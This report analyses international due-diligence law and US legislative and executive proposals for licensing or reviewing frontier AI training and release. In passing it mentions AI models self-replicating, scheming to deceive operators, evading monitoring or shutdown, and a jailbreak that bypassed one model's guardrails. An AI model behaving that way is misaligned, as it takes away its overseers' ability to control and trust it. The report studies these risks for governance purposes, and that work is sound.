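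Costa Rica had started building a road of about 160 kilometers, most of it along the San Juan River on the Nicaraguan border. It argued that an emergency excused it from assessing the impact first, but the Court found no emergency that justified skipping the assessment. Costa Rica's later studies could not replace one made in advance. Under the Court's reasoning, a state must first find out whether a planned activity poses a risk of significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must make a full assessment and, if that confirms the risk, notify and consult its neighbor where necessary to decide on precautions. The Court found Costa Rica in breach of the duty to assess even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm.

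The preliminary step is the most useful part of the case for AI, because a government cannot decide that a training run needs no assessment unless it has enough information to judge the risk. But the judgment does not establish a duty to license. Costa Rica was building the road itself, so the Court had no reason to ask whether a private builder would have needed permission. In the other case, Costa Rica challenged Nicaragua's dredging of the river, but the Court did not require a full assessment because it saw no risk of significant harm. A home state could make the same argument about a training run if it had credible evidence that the model could not escape or reach outside systems.

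Article 6 may one day become custom, as the assessment duty did, but no judgment of the International Court of Justice has yet recognized it as custom. The Court's 2025 climate opinion does not list authorization among the elements of due diligence. The Court did say there that granting licenses for fossil fuel exploration may be part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate, but it was concerned with states that approve too much rather than states that have no approval system.

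### Treaties that require a license

Some treaties expressly require prior authorization. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 provides that the activities of private bodies in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each party to have a licensing system for civil nuclear power plants and to prohibit unlicensed operation. It also requires inspections and a power to suspend, modify or revoke licenses. The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea required a special permit for some wastes and a general permit for most others. Companies that want to mine the deep seabed need approval from the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship by a state.

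Opponents of a training license can argue from these texts that states require licensing explicitly when they want it. If the duty of prevention already required a license for every dangerous activity, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety would hardly have needed the licensing requirement in Article 7. The Chemical Weapons Convention strengthens the argument because its controls vary with the level of danger. It allows the most dangerous listed chemicals to be produced only in small amounts, mainly at state-approved facilities. For plants that handle listed chemicals with wide commercial uses, it relies on declarations and inspections. The convention thus does not require a license for much of the industry, even though it covers private companies and materials that could kill on a large scale.

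Supporters can reply that treaties often spell out what general law already requires. States have repeatedly required prior approval where a single accident could be catastrophic, as with reactors and nerve agents. On this argument, the treaties are evidence of what a careful government does, and a frontier training run should also need approval if its worst outcome is comparable to a reactor's. The Commission reasoned somewhat similarly when it derived the due diligence standard from a group of treaties that included the London Convention. But it cited the articles that set out the general duty to prevent pollution, not the article on permits.

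The Outer Space Treaty is an imperfect comparison because authorization serves a different purpose there than under the duty of prevention, even though the wording is similar. Article VI makes a state directly responsible for what its private companies do in space, so the state needs control over who launches. Under the duty of prevention, a state is responsible only for its own lack of care.

One treaty does apply during a technology's development. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to check whether the weapon would be lawful. Coco and Dias argue that states should begin this review as early as possible and repeat it for weapons that keep learning. Article 36 is a useful precedent for examining a system before it is finished. But it covers a state's own weapons, not a company's general-purpose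 model, and it lets the state choose the review procedure.

These treaties do not prove that custom requires licensing, but they may affect a dispute about due diligence because they show that many governments know how to use it. A state that must employ "all means reasonably available" would struggle to argue that licensing was beyond its administrative abilities. It would instead have to explain why its other controls were good enough.

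### Does the duty cover AI at all?

All of this assumes that a general duty of prevention exists and applies to AI. Neil McDonald argued in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019) that international law contains no general obligation of due diligence, and that due diligence is a standard of care within particular rules, such as those on pollution or the protection of foreign embassies. On his view, a state that complains about another country's AI developers would first have to name the rule that the other country has broken.

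Coco and Dias agree that due diligence is a standard in many rules, but they think enough of these rules already apply. They describe a "patchwork" of duties that covers AI because international law usually applies regardless of the technology involved. Two of these duties, the rule from the Corfu Channel case and the *no-harm principle* (their name for the duty of prevention), protect states in general. The patchwork also includes human rights law and the law of war.

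Under the Corfu Channel rule, the claimant must show that the home state knew or should have known of an act that violated another state's rights. That rule suits a case in which a government hears that copies of a model are attacking foreign networks and does nothing. The no-harm principle is a more natural basis for controls before training, because it covers lawful activities and applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. But Coco and Dias also write that a state breaches this principle only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. If so, a neighboring state could not complain about a missing license until harm had occurred. In the Costa Rican road case, however, the Court found a breach of a procedural duty without proof of significant harm.

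Coco and Dias come close to recommending a license, but they do not argue that every developer must get a permit first. They write that states must have clear and comprehensive laws before "authorising the development" of AI that could foreseeably affect human rights. They want impact assessments from early conception to deployment, and they suggest that the public body which grants a patent or license should ideally audit the algorithm. Most of the examples in their 2021 chapter concern autonomous weapons, facial recognition and disinformation, not the training of general-purpose models.

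The disagreement with McDonald is therefore narrower than it sounds. Both sides could accept that the established rule on transboundary harm requires a state to control a private reactor that threatens its neighbor. They would disagree about whether that rule extends to a computer program that causes harm through networks.

Governments are deeply divided over almost the same question about cyberattacks, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions from a NATO-affiliated research center. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, many other states and the African Union treat cyber due diligence as binding. In 2021 the United States said it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation. The United Kingdom saw too little state practice to establish a specific customary rule on cyber activities, New Zealand was not yet convinced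 that one existed, and Israel accepted only a voluntary norm.

Among the states that accept a duty, Costa Rica has taken the position most favorable to an AI claim. In 2023 it adopted the wording of the Commission's Article 3 as customary law and said the duty covers non-physical harm. The Czech Republic also includes serious non-physical harm, such as interference with critical infrastructure. Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities "regardless of the nature of the activity". These statements weaken the argument that the duty covers only physical harm, such as air or water pollution, although a few governments cannot create custom that binds all states.

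Even these governments say little that supports licensing. Norway sees no legal basis for a general duty to prevent cyber operations, and both Norway and the Czech Republic deny that a state must monitor everything on its networks. In most of the national positions, a state must take reasonable steps to stop a harmful operation once it knows or should know about it. Ireland goes somewhat further and expects preventive measures against an identifiable risk. A training license applies earlier still, before any attack, so a state that relied only on the cyber positions would have a better argument for a stop power than for a license.

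Israel's reason for caution could nonetheless support the opposite conclusion about frontier AI. Israel contrasted cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralized, with a polluting power plant that a government can oversee. Frontier training is also private, but it is closer to the power plant than to ordinary network traffic because it takes place in large data centers run by a few companies. A government could find and inspect those sites without watching the whole internet.

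The United States argued for a demanding standard of due diligence in the Alabama arbitration of 1872, when it claimed compensation from Britain because private British shipyards had built warships that the Confederacy used to attack American shipping. It said the standard required "active vigilance" through "all stages of the transaction". Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal preferred the broader standard and criticized Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. The two countries had agreed special rules for the arbitration, so it does not establish a general duty to license shipyards or data centers. But the tribunal did reject the defense that a government lacked the legal power to stop a private builder, and a country with no law for halting a dangerous training run might raise that defense today.

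## What have US senators and others proposed to license?

Most of the Senate proposals that people call AI licensing concern the release of a finished model. The two bills with bipartisan sponsors, S. 5616 of 2024 and S. 2938 of 2025, would let a company train a model of any size without first getting permission, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 reportedly would not. The stage at which each proposal would let the United States refuse permission matters for the duty of prevention as well as for American companies, because the Alabama tribunal did not accept a missing legal power as an excuse.

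### The frameworks of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework outlining what they wanted in an AI bill. It has no legal force. They proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, companies would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

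The framework set no compute threshold, deadline for decisions or scale of penalties, though it would have exposed companies to enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits from people they had harmed. It also did not specify when a company would need its license. "Developing" a model normally includes training it, but a condition about testing before deployment makes most sense for a model that already exists. Congress never enacted the framework, so nobody had to resolve this ambiguity.

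In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a more precise framework. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators worried that such models could help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks, which they called extreme risks. A developer would notify an oversight body before starting a training run and would need a license before releasing the model. Licenses would come in tiers, so the body could allow a low-risk model to be published openly but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

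This plan combined registration at the training stage with approval for deployment. The senators listed a new agency, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a body drawn from several agencies as possible authorities, but did not choose one.

### S. 5616: a review before release

Eight months later the same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office and required at least eight other bodies, including the National Security Agency and the nuclear security agency, to lend it staff.

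The bill kept the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped two of its main controls. A developer would not have to notify anyone before a training run or get a license to release the finished model. The bill replaced the license with an evaluation, a notice and a review that the office could choose to carry out.

Developers would still have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and for reducing the listed risks during training, including through the choice of data. They would also have had to protect the model's parameters from theft under separate cybersecurity standards, and to report on both. An official could have fined a company that ignored these standards, but a company that followed them could have started training at any time.

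Owners of the largest data centers would have had to report where the sites were and who owned them. The bill covered any site whose machines had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. Such a site would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or slightly under 12 days. Real training usually achieves well below the theoretical maximum, perhaps 40 percent of it, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have known which sites could train a covered model in about a month, but it would not have known which of them were doing so.

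The bill would also have required cloud computing companies and sellers of advanced chips to check their foreign customers. They would have recorded each customer's name and network address, who ultimately owned the business, and where the customer would use the product. These checks would have helped when a foreign company trained AI on American machines. In that case, the International Law Commission's approach would normally place the duty to prevent harm on the United States as the host.

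#### What happens when a developer wants to release

The office would first design a standard evaluation. A developer that wanted to deploy a covered model would run the evaluation itself, submit the results and give written notice. The head of the office could then open a review and ask for more material. The review would have to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, three times as long as the early access period in Executive Order 14409. If the office found that the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, it could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for a new review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days to decide.

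No provision expressly requires the developer to wait for the office's decision. The bill bans deployment of a model that "has been prohibited from deployment" by the office, and a model under review has not yet been prohibited. On a literal reading, a developer could release a model the day after sending its notice. The Secretary could probably prevent this by requiring notice 90 days before release, since the bill allows regulations on timelines. Without such a regulation, the developer may deploy the model without approval unless the office forbids it.

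The penalties have a similar weakness. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. But the office could prohibit a model only after reviewing it, and could open a first review only after receiving a notice, so a developer that skipped the notice would avoid the prison term. It would still face fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply.

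"Deploy" meant giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so internal use, even to write the code for the next model, would not have triggered the evaluation. A covered model also had to be accessible to users in the United States. If a company trained a model in Texas and offered it only to foreign customers, the office would have had no clear basis for reviewing it, although the risk to other countries might be just as great. A prohibition also had to be based on a risk to national security, so an official worried mainly about harm to a foreign hospital would have had to explain why the danger also threatened the United States.

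#### Why loss of control falls outside the bill

The office could require developers to use the evaluation to test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. That list leaves out loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The office had to report to Congress on unforeseen risks at least every two years after an initial period of up to three years. It could have studied loss of control for those reports, but the study would not have let it demand a test or forbid a release.

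The evaluation was built around human misuse. Officials would set a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without the model, and then measure how much the model added. For example, the office would look for a result such as a moderately skilled intruder breaking into two of ten test networks unaided but seven with the model's help. The method is hard to apply to a model that copies itself on its own initiative, because there is no human user whose unaided attempt could serve as the baseline.

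The cyber category would have covered some of the ways a model could copy itself. A model that breaks into other people's servers to do so has a dangerous cyber capability, and a determined official could test for such break-ins. That official would have had a weaker case against a model that spread by renting servers with a stolen credit card or by using passwords its developer had given it for legitimate work, because neither method requires the model to be especially good at attacking networks.

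The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on December 19, 2024, and lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. Romney left the Senate at the same time. The bill is now mainly useful as a detailed example of federal review before release.

### S. 2938: compulsory testing, with licensing left for later

In September 2025, two years after calling for a license, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). They now wanted the government to test models first and then recommend a permanent system.

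The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, the training data, the parameters and details of how it trained the system. A system counts as advanced if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a legislative tracking site, although the Secretary could propose another definition for Congress to approve.

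Nobody could deploy such a system commercially without meeting these duties. The minimum fine for a violation is $1 million a day, which was the maximum in S. 5616. The later bill has no prison term.

Under S. 2938, a developer must therefore take part in the program before releasing a model, but the model doesn't have to pass the tests. If the Energy Department found that a model tries to deceive its operators, it would give the developer a formal report and recommend ways to contain the model. But the bill gives no one the power to forbid the release, so a developer that had cooperated fully could go ahead. In that respect S. 2938 is weaker than S. 5616, which let an official stop a model that failed.

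The bill covers a much broader range of risks. Congress Docket's summary of its definitions includes loss of control, scheming behavior, threats to critical infrastructure, weaponization by adversaries and serious erosion of civil liberties or markets. *Scheming* here means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. The Energy Department could examine a model's conduct even if the model offered no help to a terrorist or a hacker.

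The bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system, so the duty to cooperate seems to start before a model is finished. The Energy Department could then ask for training plans or an intermediate copy of the parameters, but it could not make the developer wait for an answer. S. 5616 defined a developer in nearly the same words, but its evaluation applied only to someone seeking to deploy.

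The Secretary must send Congress the plan for a permanent framework within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan must analyze, among other things, what the tests showed about "self-replication capabilities", scheming and the automation of AI development. It must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on that evidence. No other Senate bill discussed here expressly links replication to licensing.

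The Secretary could recommend a training license, a release license or some mix of the two, but Congress would have to pass another law before any of them took effect. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A recommendation would arrive about a year after enactment at the earliest, and any license would come later.

There is a reasonable case for this order. An agency that has tested several generations of models will write better license conditions than one that starts from nothing, and the sponsors say they want regulation to rest on data. The drawback is delay while models are changing quickly. The test results could also be awkward for a state judged by due diligence. Once the Energy Department had recorded that a model could replicate itself, the government could no longer claim ignorance of the danger, yet this bill alone would not let it stop the model's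 release.

At least one other Republican has taken up the idea. A section-by-section summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes an Energy Department program with the same name, as part of a much wider proposal that also covers chatbots and children's safety online.

Senator Mark Warner issued a framework in July 2026, and Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar held talks that September. Neither the framework nor the talks can give an agency power over developers.

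### The Sanders-Casar bill: a pause, then permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and require government permission once the pause ends.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* may cover more than its name suggests. In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Press accounts mostly describe superintelligence as AI that *exceeds* human ability. If matching it is enough,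 a developer might have to argue about whether a model already on sale falls under the ban.

The pause would reportedly start at 10^25 operations, the adjustable figure mentioned earlier, which Landes also gives in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. That is a tenth of the threshold in the two earlier bills, so the training run worked out earlier, at slightly over 10^25 operations, would fall under the pause but not under either bill. A developer could cross 10^26 by training a 300-billion-parameter model on about 56 trillion tokens.

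During the pause, no company could get permission, because the department that would grant it would not yet have its rules. The pause would end only once the department was running and had a process for reviewing models. If that took three years, development above the threshold would stop for that long. Under S. 5616, delay by officials would hold up the office rather than the developer.

Published accounts are less clear about what happens afterwards. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) mentions only federal approval before deployment. Tom's Guide reports that development would also require authorization, and *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system that would let laboratories work on advanced AI. The sponsors'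 summary refers to rules and reviews for both "development and deployment". Most of this evidence points to a training license, and the Associated Press account may be less complete.

However, Wilkins and Tom's Guide suggest different kinds of license. A permit for a laboratory would work like a bank's charter: officials examine the company once, check on it from time to time, and let it choose its own projects. Authorization for each model would let officials ask whether a particular training run was too large or too poorly secured. Only authorization for each model would reliably alert the government to a dangerous plan before training began.

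Either way, the department would see far more than the agencies in the earlier bills. Companies would have to give it complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, according to Wilkins. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or attacking computers without authorization. It could order systems disconnected and, according to Tom's Guide, modified or made inoperative.

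The sponsors' summary does not mention self-replication, but its examples overlap with it. A model that hacks into a server to copy itself carries out an unauthorized attack, and a model with copies elsewhere is harder to shut down. Casar also said the bill would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But developing a new model is different from copying an existing one, which takes no research ability.

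Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that people could be punished for recklessness in some cases, while S. 5616 punished only those who acted knowingly. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property. Wilkins also reports 10-year bans on working in the industry.

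The bill would have the United States seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. It is the only one of these bills that clearly treats the danger as shared with other countries. But the department's duty would be to protect the American public, and the published summaries do not mention informing a foreign government about a planned training run.

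Some people inside the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that companies should not be gambling on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. Their statements are evidence of concern within the industry, but they do not show that requiring a license at 10^25 operations is the right remedy.

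### Where the bills stand after the November elections

Landes reported that the Sanders-Casar bills were still in committee after the November 2026 elections. S. 2938, which the Senate sent to its Commerce Committee in 2025, has not become law either. All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless they become law first. The sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the committees.

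A party that controls the committees can hold hearings and bring a bill to a vote, but it may still lack the votes to pass it. Democrats and their independent allies had 54 Senate seats and 237 House seats in the first counts, according to Murray and Miranda in *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*. At least six Republican senators would have to join a united Democratic side to reach 60 votes. President Trump has promised vetoes, and overriding one takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, 13 Republican senators and 53 Republican representatives would have to join the Democratic side on those figures.

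AI is also competing with other issues for Congress's attention. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the new Senate majority, named the cost of living, corruption and checks on the president as his three priorities, and avoided a question about ending the 60-vote rule. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants regulation, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda "on day one", but Wilkins doubts whether more moderate Democrats will support this. S. 2938, which would postpone the decision on licensing, has a better chance of winning the Republican votes it needs because a Republican wrote it.

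### Proposals from outside Congress

Researchers discussed licensing the training stage before any senator drafted a bill on it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023) wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give regulators the means to enforce compliance, such as requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly to develop one. They suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. Several coauthors worked at AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

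Their case for acting early rests partly on what they called the proliferation problem, which is that nobody can recall a model once a thief has copied it or its developer has published it. This argument supports some control before release even if the model never tries to escape. But they regarded licensing as suitable only for the riskiest activities, and security standards for data centers might be enough to address proliferation. They listed evading human control among the dangerous capabilities a regulator should look for. Replication would be one thing to test under that heading, and the results would inform what the developer may do next.

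The campaign group ControlAI proposed stricter rules in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years. Developers would need a license before starting any training run above thresholds set by a national regulator. Operators of large computing facilities would need a separate license, giving the regulator a second way to stop unapproved runs. ControlAI would also prohibit systems capable of breaking out of their environment and systems that improve other AI systems. The first prohibition would cover a model able to copy itself onto outside computers, which could not be licensed whatever safety measures its developer took.

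The two plans would therefore treat the same test result differently. If an unfinished model copied itself to another machine in an experiment, a regulator following Anderljung and colleagues could demand better containment and allow training to continue, while ControlAI's regulator would have to stop the training. A government that cannot measure replication reliably may find Anderljung and colleagues' approach too permissive and ControlAI's too dependent on a test that might be wrong.

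The table compares the proposals whose terms appear above. "None set" means that the sponsors left the matter for later.

| Proposal | Threshold | What needs consent | Authority | Risks reviewed | Deadline | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | None set; GPT-4 as example | Developing models; stage unclear | New independent body | Broad, including high-risk uses | None set | Enforcement and lawsuits; no amounts | Never enacted |
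| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework (2024) | 10^26 | Release; notice before training | Several options | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | None set | None set | Led to S. 5616 |
| S. 5616 (2024) | 10^26 | Nothing in advance; office may forbid release | Office in Commerce Department | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | 90 days for review | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | Lapsed in January 2025 |
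| S. 2938 (2025) | 10^26 | Nothing; release requires taking part in tests | Energy Department | Broad, including loss of control and scheming | Program in 90 days; plan in 360 | At least $1 million a day | Not enacted; lapses in January 2027 |
| Sanders-Casar, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (2026) | Reportedly 10^25, adjustable | Reportedly development and release, after a pause | New Department of AI | Superintelligence and dangerous capabilities | Pause lasts until rules and reviews exist | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorization to operate | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
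| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | 10^26 as example | Wide release, possibly development | National regulator | Severe risks to public safety, including evading control | None set | None set | Research proposal |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Set by regulator | Training, and running large computing sites | National regulator | Superintelligence; bans systems that can break out | 20-year plan | Left to national law | Campaign proposal |

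## How do governments control frontier AI without a training license?

The United States has no statute written for frontier AI, but in 2026 its government kept finished models from the public through export controls and by asking a company to delay a release. Other governments rely on notification, filing rules and powers over products already on the market. A court deciding which rules are "appropriate" under the duty of prevention would probably look at how other governments handle the same risk.

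### How Washington restricted two companies' models

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to design its voluntary framework. Under the order, a developer could ask the government whether a model still "under development" counted as a covered frontier model, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive the model first. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to a Hoover Institution paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the final order as expanding voluntary oversight while "stopping short of formal licensing".

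On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, placing export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version with extra guardrails for public use. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic then cut off its customers' access to both.

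The government acted after a partner company (Amazon, according to CNN) reported a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's guardrails that unlocked Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic release Mythos to some trusted American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export them, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. It had also agreed, with no stated end date, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models.

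OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, but at the government's request it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

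### Was this licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no single step created a licensing system but that together the steps amount to one. It says the administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. It also argues that the program is "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI could hardly refuse a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise calls the June actions a de facto licensing scheme.

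The case is strongest for Anthropic, which for 18 days needed an actual license to export its models. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The case is weaker for OpenAI, because the government issued no order and the Center infers the pressure from the timing. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, the lack of a statute and the danger of political abuse. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

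In the executive order, the administration formally rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and disclaims any mandatory licensing. This is consistent with the export controls in a narrow legal sense, because the disclaimer does not affect the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports. Still, a developer who read the order on June 2 would have had little reason to expect what happened on June 12.

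All of these measures concerned the release of a model or access to it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needed permission to train its models, and the government did not order any training run to stop. The ban on foreign employees came closest to restricting training, since it could have slowed research inside Anthropic. The voluntary framework can cover a model under development, but only if the developer asks.

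Outsiders cannot tell how the framework works. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical tests should stay classified, but suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability so that developers know whether the government is reviewing them. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, other countries will find it harder to judge for themselves the risks American models pose to them.

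Routine testing before release is also voluntary. Developers can submit models to CAISI, the government's testing body, but they can stop at any time, and CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*.

The administration has since added a voluntary accord with the largest companies. On December 3 it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process for keeping its models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". A board committee at each company should review compliance by the end of January 2027. These measures could reduce risks during training, but the companies run them and choose the auditors.

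The US government requires a license to sell the most advanced chips used in training to China, but American developers need no such license to train models at home. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November the department also issued a rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centers outside China. About 10,000 chips can complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month, so a buyer with an approved order could train very large models without further approval.

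### The FRONTIER Act: who is covered

The most detailed plan for replacing these improvised controls is the Great American AI Act, a House draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June. It would have written existing federal AI programs into law and blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

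The draft led to a bill on frontier models, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced on July 23. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It divides their developers into three groups:

- A *frontier developer* is any company that has trained such a model or started to.
- A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
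- A *very large* one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a group. A company that spent $3 billion but had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest group and avoid the audits, however large its training runs. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made smaller runs dangerous.

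The bill defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore covers loss of control, which S. 5616 did not. It also does not require the victims to be in the United States, so harm to people abroad could justify action.

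### Registration, audits and incident reports

A large developer would have to file a statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Unlike a licensing authority, the department would have no power to refuse a proper filing. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company would renew it each year. It would not have to mention any particular training run, so the department would know which large companies build frontier models but not when one of them is about to start a new run.

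Large developers would also have to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The plan would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. An outside auditor with access to the company's staff, systems and records would check each year whether it had kept to its plan. A company that broke its own plan could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

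A company could pass an audit by following its plan even if the plan is poor. For very large developers, the bill would add a check on whether the plan is good enough. They would have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess their safeguards. The bill would not require a license for the training itself. The organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the safeguards.

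The verifier would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least once every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether it was adequate. No provision expressly fines a company for rejecting a recommended fix. But if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

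All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the department. Such incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers would also submit a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These duties would give the government some information about what happens before a model's release, for which it now relies on what companies volunteer.

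### The power to suspend training

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore stop a model while it is still being trained. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without first warning the company if there were no time to do so.

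If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, it would take effect at once, and the company would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If the company asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by April 10. The provisional order would lapse by April 15, so the department would need a full written finding and a final order by then. A final order issued that day would last until July 14, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the latest facts.

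The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Before a final order, it could bring only constitutional claims against the provisional order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

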